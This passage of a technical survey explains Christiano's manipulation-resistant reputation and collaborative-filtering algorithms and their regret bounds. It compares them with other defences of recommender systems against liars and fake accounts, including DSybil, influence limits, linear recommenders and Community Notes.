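Christiano's remedy is to treat a labelling as a change to the learner's current policy instead of a policy in its own right. In a market where only the users have losses, two labels are enough, "in" and "out". A labelling then selects a group of users and resources, and it changes the policy as follows:

- If the user and the resource are both in, accept the interaction.
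- If the user is in and the resource is out, decline it.
- If the user is out, keep the current probability of accepting.

The semidefinite algorithm, used here as a subroutine, gives a probability to every pair of labels for the user and the resource. Let J be the probability that both are in, and C the probability that only the user is. If the learner currently accepts with probability q and then applies a change drawn from these probabilities, its new probability of accepting is

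J + (1 − J − C)q.

With J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, a current probability of 0.5 rises to 0.6, and one of 0.9 falls to 0.84. A probability of 0.75 does not change, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. In general, the proposed changes have no net effect when q = J/(J + C), and this is the probability the learner uses. With two labels, J + C is the probability that the user is in the group, so q is the probability that the resource is in the group given that the user is.

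The learner assigns each change a loss equal to the reported loss ℓ times the resulting change in the probability of accepting. Starting an interaction raises that probability by 1 − q, so the assigned loss is (1 − q)ℓ. Stopping it lowers the probability by q, so the assigned loss is −qℓ. In the example, the average assigned loss is 0.3 × 0.25ℓ − 0.1 × 0.75ℓ = 0 whatever the user reports, so a false report cannot make the subroutine's own choices look good or bad.

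A full round has five steps.

1. The learner sees the user and the resource.
2. The subroutine returns the probabilities of their labels, from which the learner calculates J, C and q.
3. The learner accepts with probability q̂ = (1 − η)q + η, which is slightly higher than q and never below η.
4. If it accepts, it divides the reported loss by q̂ to get an estimate. If it declines, the estimate is 0.
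5. It charges the subroutine (1 − q) times the estimate for starting the interaction, −q times the estimate for stopping it, and nothing for leaving it alone.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the user in the example reports a loss of 0.8 after a purchase. Then q̂ is 0.775 and the estimate is 1.03. The subroutine receives a charge of 0.26 for "start" and −0.77 for "stop", so it moves towards stopping such purchases.

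Christiano compares this with Blum and Mansour's method for limiting swap regret, which is how much a learner would have gained by switching to a different action every time it took a particular one. In both cases the learner picks a policy that the proposed changes leave unchanged.

### Why the regret is low for every group

For any group H, one possible labelling marks the members of H and their best resources as "in" and everything else as "out". Applying it to the learner's policy would make the members of H accept exactly the resources in the benchmark and change nothing for other users. Ignoring the small extra probability η, the total charge for this labelling is therefore OPT(H) minus the actual loss of H, which is −Regret(H).

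The subroutine's own total charge is 0. Its guarantee states that this total exceeds that of any fixed labelling by at most some error, so

0 ≤ −Regret(H) + error,

and the regret of H is at most the error. The learner never needs to know H, because every group has a labelling of its own and the subroutine competes with all of them at once.

Reports from users outside H affect only the error term. In the paid-review example, the labelling with the 950 honest users and seller F would save 38 each time all the honest users meet E. The liars' praise of E can't cancel this saving because the labelling doesn't change their rounds.

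The members of H don't need to have the same average losses, and the losses may change over time. The guarantee therefore still applies when a seller delivers promptly to well-known reviewers but cheats newcomers. The newcomers are also a group, and the best set of resources for them excludes this seller.

When both parties are users, the learner must also protect members of H who come second in the pair. Christiano uses a third label for this, so that a group can stop such interactions as well. (One of the printed rules names the first party twice, where it should name both parties.)

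### Why the learner must accept some bad interactions

A learner that always declines a seller gets no new reports, so it can't find out whether the seller has improved or whether the early bad reports were false. Accepting every interaction with probability at least η lets the learner continue to receive reports. It also limits the noise in the estimates, whose average square is at most 1/q̂ and therefore at most 1/η.

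The regret bound has three parts. Extra interactions cost honest users at most η per round, or ηT in total. If the subroutine has step size s, noise in the estimates adds about sT/η. Learning the labels adds about N/s, because the range of the log-determinant penalty is proportional to N. Christiano sets s = η², which gives

Regret(H) ≤ O(ηT + N/η²).

This follows from Theorem 18 and the bound for the log determinant. The two terms are equal when η = (N/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3). Other values of s can't improve the order. For a given η, the best s is √(Nη/T), which makes the last two parts sum to 2√(NT/η). Balancing this sum against ηT again gives η = (N/T)^(1/3) and s = η².

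In the market with 200 sellers and 1,000 users who meet 100 sellers each, the rate of forced interactions η is 0.23. The learner accepts nearly a quarter of the interactions it would otherwise certainly decline. After 10,000 encounters per user, the rate is still 5%.

With constants set to 1 and 100 encounters per user, the bound on total regret is about 22,900, or 24 for each of 950 honest users. The same total applies to smaller groups, so their bound per user is larger. Since no user's regret can exceed 100, the bound is uninformative for groups of fewer than 229 users. At 10,000 encounters per user, it is informative for groups of 50, but barely useful.

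The bound is also little help against mild attacks. In the example with sellers E and F, if each user meets both equally often, honest users lose an average of 0.02 per encounter to the liars' simple strategy. The bound falls below this loss only after about 146,000 encounters per user, compared with about 900 if the liars report ten times as often and make E's customers lose 0.25.

As in the bandit problem, very active liars can raise the bound. If 50 of them have 10,000 encounters each while honest users have 100 each, the bound rises from 24 to 79 per honest user, even if the designer chose η to account for this. In 2014 Christiano said an important goal was a bound that counts only honest users' interactions, because dishonest users can fabricate many interactions among themselves. Until someone finds such a bound, a quota per user would help here too.

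The model also assumes that each report arrives before the next decision. If 500 shoppers meet a new fraudulent seller at the same moment, all of them may buy before the first complaint arrives. With k simultaneous interactions, the 2014 protocol has regret of at least order k. Christiano suspected that a better protocol could reduce this to a factor of log k.

### A lower bound that needs no liars

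No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(NT). Christiano proves this in Theorem 19 using a single honest user who meets about N resources in rotation. In each round, a fair coin toss sets the loss to 1 or −1.

The learner can't predict the tosses, so its expected total loss is 0 whatever it does. But some resources do well by luck. Each one appears T/N times, and its total loss differs from zero by about 0.8√(T/N) on average. About half of the totals are negative, and the benchmark includes exactly those resources. OPT(H) is therefore about

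−N × 0.4√(T/N) = −0.4√(NT),

and the regret is 0.4√(NT). With 200 sellers and 100 encounters with each, the benchmark is about −800 and the learner's expected loss is 0.

(The dissertation prints the inequality with OPT(H) above the learner's loss. That would be correct for payoffs, but for losses the learner's total has to be the larger one.)

This bound comes from having to learn about many resources. It also applies to a pooled learner that knows H, so the theorem doesn't show that liars cause any harm. The result is also weaker for a market with many more users than sellers. With 200 sellers, the argument gives a lower bound of 0.4√(200T) on regret, however many users there are.

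In the 2014 version, Christiano compares two groups of users instead. A similar comparison shows that the number of users also matters. Suppose 1,000 users each meet the same seller 100 times, and coin tosses again set the losses. One group contains the users whose losses add up to less than zero, and the other contains everyone else. In hindsight, the first group should always have bought and the second never. The two groups' benchmarks add up to about −4,000, while the learner's expected total loss is 0. So for some sequence of losses, one group has regret of at least 2,000, or about 4 per member.

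Everyone is honest in this example too, and each group contains about half the users, so the example doesn't rule out a better guarantee for a group that leaves out only a few users. Christiano lists as an open question whether regret could depend on the number of users outside H instead of on N. Such a bound could help greatly when 90% or 99% of users are honest.

### From n^(2/3) to √n

If the users far outnumber the resources, T is about nN, where n is the number of decisions per user. The upper bound on regret per user is then n^(2/3) and the lower bound is √n, ignoring constants. At n = 100 these are 21.5 and 10, and at n = 1,000 they are 100 and 31.6. Regret per decision falls to 0.1 after 1,000 decisions per user if regret matches the upper bound, and after 100 if it matches the lower bound. It falls to 0.01 after a million and 10,000 decisions, respectively.

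A learner with unlimited computing power could reach the faster rate, for example by running the robust bandit learner with every possible set of sellers as an expert. This learner has two actions, accept and decline, so S is 2, and for 200 sellers ln M is 139. The table gives the bounds per honest user for 200 sellers and 1,000 users, 50 of whom are outside H, with constants set to 1 and θ = 0.95 for the filter.

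| Decisions per user | Semidefinite algorithm | Every set of sellers as an expert | Pooled learner that knows H | User alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 112 | 27 | 17 | 527 |
| 10,000 | 519 | 86 | 54 | 1,665 |

At 100 decisions, a user learning alone has met at most half of the sellers, and the bound on that user's regret unsurprisingly exceeds the maximum possible regret. The semidefinite algorithm's bound is below that maximum, but it is nearly three times the impractical learner's bound, and the ratio grows with more decisions. After about 11 million decisions per user, even learning alone has a better bound than the semidefinite algorithm.

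The gap arises from the way the subroutine handles noise. Its error term uses the largest squared charge for any pair of labels, even if the subroutine gives that pair almost no probability. When q is 0.01 and losses are 1 or −1, this largest squared charge averages about 98. Multiplicative weights over all labellings would count each squared charge in proportion to its probability. At the fixed point, the average would be at most

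(1/q) × (J(1 − q)² + Cq²) = (J + C)(1 − q),

which is never more than 1. In the example with J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, it is only 0.1. The noise term would then be ηT with a step size of η, and the whole bound would be ηT + N/η, or order √(NT) at the best η. The learner would still need to accept every interaction with probability at least η, to keep single estimates from becoming too large, but this costs no more than another ηT.

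An efficient version would therefore need a semidefinite algorithm whose error term weights the squared charges in the same way. Christiano notes that such an algorithm would also let contextual bandits use known relationships between users.

### The 2014 and 2016 versions

Christiano first presented the method as a reputation system. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites Resnick and colleagues, who define such a system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback on participants' past behaviour. The review also notes an older result from economics that an agent in a repeated game may profit from building a reputation for being a type it is not.

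The 2014 algorithm stores a probability of accepting for every pair of objects, starting at 1. After each round it adjusts the whole table by

P ← P + J(1 − P) − CP,

where J and C again come from the semidefinite subroutine. If J and C stayed the same, P would converge to J/(J + C), the probability that the later algorithm uses straight away.

With payoffs between −ρ and ρ, the 2014 regret bound is of order ρN^(1/3)T^(2/3), the same rate as in the dissertation. The main difficulty in 2014 was that the proof needed a small step size to ensure that the table changes little from round to round. Christiano noted that removing this obstacle would not be enough, because the rest of the analysis would also need tightening. The dissertation removed it, but noise in the estimates leads to the same rate. Christiano's 2014 conjecture that regret of order ρ√(NT) is possible was still open for efficient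 algorithms in 2017.

The conference version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), claims near-optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user, even if most users are malicious. The abstract gives no rate. A regret bound of n^(2/3) per user over n decisions would fit the claim, since it doesn't depend on the number of users, but the number of interactions needed grows quickly with the accuracy required. It is about 1/ε³ for an average regret of ε per decision.

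### When one side gains and the other pays

Both of these versions also cover interactions in which the two parties have different payoffs. The 2014 paper's example is a community whose members can do each other favours. In each round, a randomly chosen user, Alice, can give up 1 unit of payoff to help another, Bob. The favour is worth slightly more than 1 to him on average, but each time he gets either a large benefit or nothing. If Alice says she helped and Bob says he received nothing, other users can't tell whether Alice lied, Bob lied or the favour failed.

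Suppose a favour is worth 2.2 or 0 with equal probability, the average net gain is 0.1, and 95% of users are honest. Ignoring constants, the 2014 bound guarantees honest users an overall gain after about 14,500 rounds per user. With regret of order ρ√(NT), the same guarantee would take about 590 rounds per user. This agrees with Christiano's estimate that better bounds could cut the interactions needed from tens of thousands to hundreds.

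The guarantee requires one of three conditions:

- One party is a resource with no payoff of its own.
- Users can make payments to each other. After each interaction, the one who did better pays the other half the difference, so both end up with the same payoff.
- Any two honest users have equal expected payoffs from meeting, given everything known beforehand. In the favours example, this means that Alice is as likely to get a chance to help Bob as he is to help her.

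A condition like this is necessary. If Alice could help Bob in every round and he could never help her, helping would be best for the pair, but not helping would be best for Alice. No protocol could then satisfy the guarantee both for the pair and for Alice alone.

For the third condition, Christiano introduces a digital currency that records who owes favours to the community. A simple version, in which users pay a fixed price for each favour, often breaks down. Balances can't go below zero, so honest users who run out of currency have to stop dealing with each other. Manipulators can cause this by doing many favours and hoarding the currency. Issuing more currency would relieve the shortage but also let dishonest users run up larger debts.

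Christiano's version adds the change in the logarithm of a user's wealth, suitably scaled, to the user's payoff. It then sets the transfer so that both parties have the same adjusted payoff, which is the average of their actual payoffs weighted by their wealth. If Alice and Bob both have wealth 1 and Alice does Bob a favour, the adjusted payoff is on average (−1 + 1.1)/2 = 0.05. If Bob's wealth has fallen to 0.25, it is

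(1 × −1 + 0.25 × 1.1)/1.25 = −0.58,

so the learner treats favours to Bob as harmful. A favour from Bob to Alice, on the other hand, now counts as 0.68. The average over both directions is again 0.05, so two honest users who have equal chances to help still benefit from meeting, even if one of them is in debt. A user who only takes favours becomes steadily less attractive to deal with.

Each transfer changes wealth by at most a small percentage, so wealth never reaches zero and the system never has to block honest users for lack of funds. Total wealth stays constant, which limits how far adjusted payoffs can drift from real ones. The currency adds regret of order ρ√(NT), less than the main term. (The paper prints the transfer rate as √(NT), but the proof needs √(N/T).) If the two parties' reports lead to different adjusted payoffs, the learner records the worst possible payoff for that interaction.

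The dissertation covers only equal losses and refers to the 2014 paper for the currency. With unequal payoffs, even users who mean well have a reason to misreport, because the transfer depends on how much each of them claims to have gained. Bob would owe less if he understated his benefit. Christiano argues that no protocol can fully remove this incentive. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a buyer and a seller who know only their own valuations can't always make every worthwhile trade if both report in their own interest. He sketches how a protocol that met his guarantee in an equilibrium of self-interested users would contradict this theorem. His guarantee therefore assumes that honest users follow the protocol even when a small lie would benefit them.

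## Using known relationships between users, and the problem of fake accounts

The guarantees so far add a fixed amount of possible harm for every user outside H, so one attacker can weaken them by opening many accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. If 1,000 honest users share a marketplace with 10,000 fake accounts, and every account makes 100 decisions, the weak filter's bound is 210 per honest user, more than the 100 that an honest user could lose. Quotas don't help, because every new account gets its own quota.

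An attacker can easily create fake accounts but may find it harder to befriend honest people. Christiano therefore gives the learner a relationship graph, which records known ties between users, such as friendships on a social network. If honest users have few ties to fake accounts, the learner can use the graph to tell the two groups apart.

### Counting ties instead of accounts

Suppose each of the N users has d ties, so there are Nd/2 ties in total. Then α_E(H) is the share of these ties that join a member of H to someone outside H. If there are c such ties, α_E(H) = 2c/(Nd).

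With 1,000 honest users, 1,000 fakes and d = 100, there are 100,000 ties. If 1% of the honest users' ties lead to fakes, there are 1,000 crossing ties, and α_E(H) is 0.01 even though half of all accounts are fake. Adding another 1,000 fakes with ties only to other fakes would lower α_E(H) further. The product N × α_E(H) = 2c/d would stay at 20, because neither d nor the number of crossing ties, c, would change.

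Christiano's introduction defines α_E(H) differently, as the share of H's own ties that lead outside H. The two definitions are similar for large groups, but the bounds use the one based on the share of all ties.

### Adding the graph to the penalty

The filters described earlier learn about each user separately. The graph filter instead uses the log-determinant method for predicting pairs of labels. Each expert has its own matrix X with L = 2 labels, "in" and "out", and its participation for a user is the probability that the user is "in". Christiano adds a term to the penalty that rewards agreement between tied users:

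R_E(X) = −log det(LX + I) − (L/d) × Σ P(u and v have the same label).

The sum runs over all tied pairs and counts each tie twice, once in each direction.

Known relationships let the filter apply what it learns about one account to that account's friends. If 101 fake accounts are all tied to one another and to nobody else, minimising the penalty gives each a starting participation of 1/2 and complete certainty that they share a label. Participation falls to 1/10 once the ring's reports add up to an excess loss of about 8.7/η, if the members share that loss equally. A user with no ties takes 2.4/η to reach the same level, so 101 unconnected fakes would take 238/η in total. With η = 0.2, about 43 reports with an excess loss of 1 are enough to reduce the expert's participation to 1/10 for the whole ring, and no member has to report twice.

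### Why the filter cost falls

The new term is linear in X, so it does not change the curvature of the penalty. The filter cost R(H) is therefore the penalty for the correct labelling minus the lowest penalty of any matrix.

In the correct labelling, a fraction 1 − α_E(H) of tied pairs agree, so the new term equals −LN(1 − α_E(H)). The log-determinant term is never positive, so the penalty is at most the new term.

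The lowest penalty can't be far below −LN, because a matrix can't combine great uncertainty with close agreement between friends. Christiano proves this one eigenvector of X at a time. Write λ for L times the eigenvalue, and μ for how closely tied users agree along that eigenvector, where 1 means they always have equal entries and 0 means no relation. The eigenvector's contribution to −R_E is

λμ + log(1 + λ) ≤ (1 + 1/d)λ + 16μ² log d.

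The values of λ add up to LN. The values of μ² add up to at most LN/d, because a graph with so few ties has close agreement in only a few directions. The lowest penalty is therefore at least −LN(1 + 1/d + 16(log d)/d), and the gap is at most

LN(α_E(H) + 1/d + 16(log d)/d).

The filter cost is thus of order N(α_E(H) + (log d)/d), compared with order N for the same method without a graph.

Christiano shows that a term of order N/d is unavoidable. If the users form N/d closed groups of d people and only one member of each group ever makes a decision, the ties contain no useful information and the learner faces N/d unrelated users. He knows of no statistical reason for the extra factor of log d.

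### The resulting bounds

With experts whose losses are all visible, regret on H is of order

√(T(ln M + N(α_E(H) + (log d)/d))).

For collaborative filtering, the bound is ηT + N(α_E(H) + (log d)/d)/η², up to constants. With the best choice of η, it becomes the earlier rate N^(1/3)T^(2/3) times the cube root of α_E(H) + (log d)/d. When α_E(H) = 0.01 and d = 1,000, that cube root is about 0.26. If users far outnumber resources and constants are set to 1, the bound per user after 100 decisions each falls from about 22 to 5.5.

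N here includes the resources, so they need ties too. Ties are natural when the resources are drivers who meet passengers, but it's less clear what a tie to a film or a seller would mean. A market with 200 sellers and a million users could leave the sellers without ties with little harm. Contextual bandits can't use the graph yet because this filter is only weakly competitive.

### Users who make one decision each

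Christiano gives the cost per user as roughly √(n × α_E(H)) and says that this is already meaningful when each user makes a single decision. The formula leaves out the (log d)/d term, which can be the larger of the two. With the printed constant of 16, that term is about 0.11 at d = 1,000 but about 0.74 at d = 100, which is no better than the log 2 ≈ 0.69 that the same method achieves without a graph. Christiano doesn't calculate these figures, and he doesn't try to keep the constant small in his proof.

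Maximising directly over λ shows that log d − 1 + 1/d can replace 16 log d in the inequality. Including the separate 1/d, the second term is then about 0.046 at d = 100 and 0.007 at d = 1,000. For one decision per user and α_E(H) = 0.01, this gives regret bounds of 0.67 and 0.37 per user, with the other constants set to 1. But the proof also multiplies ηT by 12 when losses lie between −1 and 1, which raises the bounds to 2.3 and 1.3. A user can lose at most 2 relative to the benchmark, so the claim holds at d = 1,000, though the protection is weak, but the proof doesn't establish it at d = 100.

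The graph is more useful when users make more decisions and there are many fake accounts. The table gives bounds per honest user in a large market where each account makes 100 decisions and 1% of honest users' ties lead to fakes. It uses the smaller constant for the graph filter and sets the other constants to 1. With 100 experts, the bound for learning alone is again 43.

| Fakes per honest user | Weak filter | Prior filter | Graph filter, d = 100 | Graph filter, d = 1,000 |
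|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 28 | 24 | 13 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 210 | 37 | 68 | 29 |

With the printed constant of 16, the graph filter's bounds in the middle row would be 49 and 20.

When fake accounts are rare, the weak filter does at least as well without a graph, because it starts by treating every user as honest. With one fake account per honest user, using the graph cuts the bound by at least half. With ten fake accounts per honest user, the prior filter beats the graph filter at d = 100, because the prior filter's bound counts only the honest users' rounds.

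The graph therefore reduces the harm from fake accounts but doesn't eliminate it. A fake account with no honest friends adds 1 to the weak filter's penalty, but only 0.09 to the graph filter's at d = 100 and 0.014 at d = 1,000. An attacker with enough accounts can still make the bound useless, since each account also adds its own rounds to T.

### Fakes with honest friends, and honest users with few

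Each tie between an honest user and a fake account adds 4/d to the filter cost. At d = 100, a fake account with 25 honest friends adds 1 through those ties alone, which is as much as it would add to the cost of the weak filter. A fake account with only honest friends adds 4. So using the graph is a disadvantage if people accept friend requests from strangers or if the attacker takes over accounts that already have honest friends.

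Systems that use a social network to decide which accounts to admit have similar problems. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes several such systems and cites a lower bound on the number of fake accounts they admit. If g ties join honest users to malicious ones, methods based on how well connected the network is can't keep the number of admitted fakes below order g. This may be too many for a recommender, where perhaps 1% of honest users vote on any one item. If each user has ten ties and the attacker compromises 0.1% of honest accounts, g is 1% of the honest population, so there can be as many fakes as honest voters.

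Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu (2016), in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, note that earlier methods typically assume that ties to honest users are hard to create, and limit the damage per tie. They report that these methods miss a simple class of attacks. A less ambitious goal is to certify only a core of honest accounts and no fakes, which leaves honest people on the edge of the network uncertified.

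Christiano's filter uses ties between users only to set its starting assumptions, which a user's own reports can override, so it doesn't exclude anyone because of who they are connected to. His bounds assume that every user has d ties, which he says is only for convenience. But if d is 100 and a newcomer has two ties, the agreement term has only 2% of its usual strength for the newcomer, so the filter must learn almost entirely from their own reports.

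The graph also helps less when H is a group with a shared taste. If friends' tastes are no more alike than strangers', a group of half the users has an α_E(H) of about 0.5, and the filter cost is again of order N.

### DSybil

Yu and colleagues' system, DSybil, judges other accounts by how useful their past votes have been to one particular user, Alice, and needs no social network. It helps her choose among items that are either good or bad for her, such as news stories or downloaded files. It relies on "guides", honest users who share her taste and seldom vote for anything she would consider bad. A small number D of these guides must together have voted for a large fraction f of the good items, for example 60%, and at least a fraction p of the items on offer must be good.

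DSybil keeps a trust score for every voter, starting at zero, and works as follows.

1. If the voters for some item have a total trust above a threshold, recommend that item. Otherwise recommend a random one.
2. If a random item turns out to be good, divide a small amount of trust among its voters who have none, then double the trust of all its voters.
3. If any recommended item turns out to be bad, halve the trust of its voters.
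4. If an item above the threshold turns out to be good, change nothing.

The last rule prevents fakes from earning trust by voting for items that Alice would have received anyway. Fakes can gain trust only when a random item is good, and they lose trust equal to at least half the threshold for each bad item they push over it. Guides need only a logarithmic number of doublings before they can decide a recommendation with their votes alone.

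If at most M fakes and W honest users vote for any item, the expected number of bad recommendations is at most

((1 + 2p)/(pf)) × D × log₂(4(W + M)),

with the logarithm rounded up. Yu and colleagues prove that the order D log M is optimal in their model. With p = 0.5, f = 0.6, D = 5 and W = 1,000, the bound is about 430 for a thousand fake voters per item and 1,200 for ten billion. Over a year of reading 20 stories a day, 1,200 bad recommendations would be about 16% of the total.

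Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from the news site Digg, where stories had on average 1,239 honest voters. Even with up to ten billion fake voters per story, about 12% of recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% for a user who had been on the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4% after a month. To limit fake votes, the service would make each voting account solve a one-minute computational puzzle every week, so an attacker would need about a million computers to reach ten billion votes.

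The logarithm makes DSybil far more resistant to large numbers of fakes than Christiano's algorithms are. But DSybil requires that Alice receive advice from the same guides repeatedly and that each item be clearly good or bad. Christiano pointed out in 2014 that his own setting lacks this repetition, because only a handful of users know anything about a given decision. DSybil also gives Alice almost no help with her first decision, when no guide has any trust yet and she gets a random item. Yu and colleagues find that the time honest users spend with the system matters far more than their number.

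### Charging for accounts

Christiano's proposed entry fee would compensate honest users for the harm that new accounts can do. With a fixed step size η, each extra account outside H raises the weak filter's bound by 1/η + ηn. For 1,000 users, 50 of them outside H, and 100 decisions per user, η is about 0.022 and the increase is about 47. The unit is the most a user can lose on one decision. If each fake account paid 47 and the money went to the honest users, their guarantee after compensation would be no worse than before, however many accounts the attacker opened.

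The main difficulty is deciding who gets the money. If all accounts pay the fee and share the proceeds equally, everyone gets their own money back. If each newcomer's fee goes to the existing members, fake accounts that join early collect money from honest users who join later. The service could refund users who behave well, but an attacker could wait for the refund before lying. The filters also don't produce an overall rating of a user, since each expert has its own participation level for that user.

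The fee would also have to be in the same units as users' losses. Honest newcomers would pay 47 up front, more than the bound of 43 for learning alone, so they would have little reason to join without a refund. Yu and colleagues object that charging for accounts could undermine the reason online recommenders are popular.

A relationship graph could make the fee smaller. At the same step size and d = 100, the fee would be about 6 for an account tied only to fakes, plus 1.8 for each honest user it befriends. This would penalise honest newcomers for making honest friends unless the service could tell them apart from fakes.

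A single payment also can't cover unlimited use. With visible losses, going from 100 to 10,000 decisions multiplies the harm per fake account by about 10 when the designer chooses η for the longer period. In collaborative filtering, where Christiano's bound grows with n^(2/3), the factor is about 22. So the service would need to charge repeatedly, though less per decision over time. Even then, a merchant could bribe established customers who had already paid.

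## Other defences for recommenders, and attacks on systems in use

A bribed customer has a genuine account, perhaps with years of honest reviews behind it, so an entry fee or a check for fake accounts offers little protection. Another approach is to limit how much any account can influence recommendations. Resnick and Sami introduced one such algorithm, the influence limiter, in 2007 and summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

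### Influence that raters have to earn

The influence limiter caps the harm raters can do at about the amount of good they have already done. It protects one user at a time, here called Alice. The recommender predicts how much Alice will like each item and updates that prediction whenever someone else rates the item.

1. When Bob rates an item, the system records how far his rating moves the prediction for Alice.
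2. If Alice later rates the item herself, the system calculates whether Bob made the prediction more or less accurate, and changes his balance accordingly.
3. It limits the weight of Bob's next rating so that, at worst, the rating can cost no more than his balance.

Every account starts with a balance of c/k, where k is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the maximum total damage allowed. No account can do net damage of more than c/k, so k accounts together can do at most c, however many items they rate. Copying earlier raters earns almost nothing, because an account gets credit only for the change it causes.

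However, the system gives honest newcomers little influence. With c = 1 and k = 1,000, a new rater's balance is 0.001. If it doubles with each useful rating, it takes ten useful ratings to reach 1, or 20 if the system must withstand a million fakes. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(k/c). They also prove that any system with the same protection loses this much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from someone guessing at random. Therefore, no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fakes.

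Raters can choose what to rate, and the limit on damage holds whatever share of them is honest. Honest raters don't need to have anything in common with one another, but their ratings are useful only if they help predict Alice's. Alice must also rate some of the items they rate, because otherwise nobody can earn influence over her recommendations.

The main gap is that the system penalizes Bob only for his immediate effect on a prediction, although a false rating can also change how the recommender interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out these later effects. Christiano's measure of regret includes them, since it counts everything that honest users lose.

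### Why nearest neighbours are easy to fool

A nearest-neighbour recommender predicts Alice's opinion of a product by finding users with similar histories and averaging their ratings. A fake account can become her neighbour by rating most products as honest users do, and then mislead her about one product.

Yan and Van Roy (2009) point out in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* that Alice's own ratings may not expose fake users. Each new rating she gives changes who her neighbours are, and it can remove honest users while keeping the fake ones that misled her.

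They show that a class of "linear" recommenders does better. A linear recommender predicts Alice's ratings from a probability distribution over possible sets of ratings. If a share r of the data is false, this distribution is the average

(1 − r)P + rQ,

where P is what the recommender would learn from the honest data alone and Q is what it would learn from the false data. Every rating from Alice shifts weight towards whichever of the two predicted it better.

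Yan and Van Roy measure the harm by distortion, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the false data. (This is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) After Alice has rated n products,

distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)).

The bound holds because the average distribution gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that P gives it. The total divergence over all n ratings is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)), and dividing by n gives the bound. Like the prior filter's penalty, ln(1/(1 − r)) is the logarithm of a starting weight, and the learner incurs it only once.

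In Yan and Van Roy's example, a recommender correctly predicts 80% of yes/no ratings when all the data is honest. If 10% of the data is false, a new user has to rate about 21 products before the bound guarantees at least 75% accuracy. The same formula gives about 140 ratings if half the data is false and 460 if 90% is.

In tests on Netflix ratings with added false data, the distortion of a nearest-neighbour method was far above this bound, while that of kernel density estimation and naive Bayes stayed below it.

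The bound covers the average over products, so it gives little protection against a merchant who wants to promote just one. Suppose 10% of profiles match the honest ones except that they all praise one product. The recommender can't use Alice's other ratings to distinguish these profiles from honest ones, so they keep 10% of the weight however many products she rates. If the honest data implies a 30% chance that she likes the product, the recommender predicts 37%. A shift this small can reverse the order of two similar products, as in the earlier example of the 50 liars.

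Users can choose what to rate, and their choices may depend on their tastes. But the guarantee applies to a user whose ratings follow the distribution learned from honest data, so it means little for someone whose tastes are unlike those of earlier users.

### Assigning people what to rate

If liars can choose what to rate, they can all rate the same item. *Collaborative Scoring with Dishonest Participants* (Gilbert, Malakouti Rad and colleagues, 2010) prevents this by assigning items at random. In its model, each of N users likes or dislikes each of N items but has time to try only about B of them. The aim is to predict every user's opinion of the items they haven't tried. Each honest user must belong to a group of at least N/B users, any two of whom disagree on at most D items.

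1. The protocol draws a random sample of objects and estimates every user's opinion of them.
2. It puts users with similar opinions of the sample into clusters of at least N/B.
3. For each object, it picks a few members of each cluster at random and asks them to try it.
4. The majority opinion among those members becomes the prediction for the whole cluster.

Nobody knows D in advance, so the protocol tries 1, 2, 4 and so on. Each user then tests a few objects to find out which set of predictions suits them best. Liars could try to rig the random draws, so the users elect a leader to make the draws, using a method that picks an honest leader with at least constant probability. They repeat the whole process several times.

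With up to N/(3B) liars, the predictions for each honest user are wrong on at most a constant times D objects. Even without liars, no algorithm with a budget of B can guarantee fewer than about D/4 errors, so liars increase the worst-case number of errors by at most a constant factor.

This works because liars make up at most a third of any cluster, so they can swing the vote only on objects that already divide its honest members. Since these members have similar tastes, there are at most order D such objects.

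The share of liars must be small. With 1,000 users and a budget of ten objects each, clusters have at least 100 members and the protocol tolerates 33 liars, or 3.3% of users. Doubling the budget allows clusters as small as 50 but halves the number of liars the protocol can tolerate.

The logarithmic factors also matter in practice. One step of the protocol requires each user to try about B(ln N)^3.5 objects, ignoring constants, which is about 98,000 objects for a million users and B = 10. Few customers would agree to try that many, or to let the system choose what they buy. Random assignment has still proved useful in practice, as in Community Notes, discussed below.

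### When most of the data is false

If 80% of the data is false, liars can invent four alternatives that look just as plausible as the truth, so no algorithm can reliably pick out the genuine data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant study two ways around this problem in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016).

In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. In this example, the list would need at least five answers. In the semi-verified model, the algorithm also gets a few data points known to be genuine, which it can use to choose from the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that the number of verified points can be far smaller than the number of quantities to estimate. But the final answer can be no more accurate than the best one on the list, and with earlier algorithms even the best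 one was only roughly accurate.

A recommender could use Alice's own ratings as the verified data. The algorithm would use everyone's reports to produce a few possible lists of good sellers, and Alice's purchases would show which list suits her. This is similar to Christiano's argument that a user in a small group still has to find out which group they belong to.

Honest users must have more in common here than in Christiano's model, because all the genuine data must come from one distribution. Users can choose what to rate only if their choices are part of that distribution, for example if each data point is one user's whole history.

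### Manipulating Community Notes

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta now uses a similar system. X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so researchers can test how well an algorithm in real use withstands false ratings.

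The core of the system is matrix factorisation, a common method in recommenders. It approximates each rating by

overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

A rater's viewpoint and a note's slant are each a single number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If only people on one side like a note, the product of viewpoint and slant accounts for their support, and the note's score stays low. X shows a note if its score exceeds 0.4, which usually requires support from people who tend to disagree.

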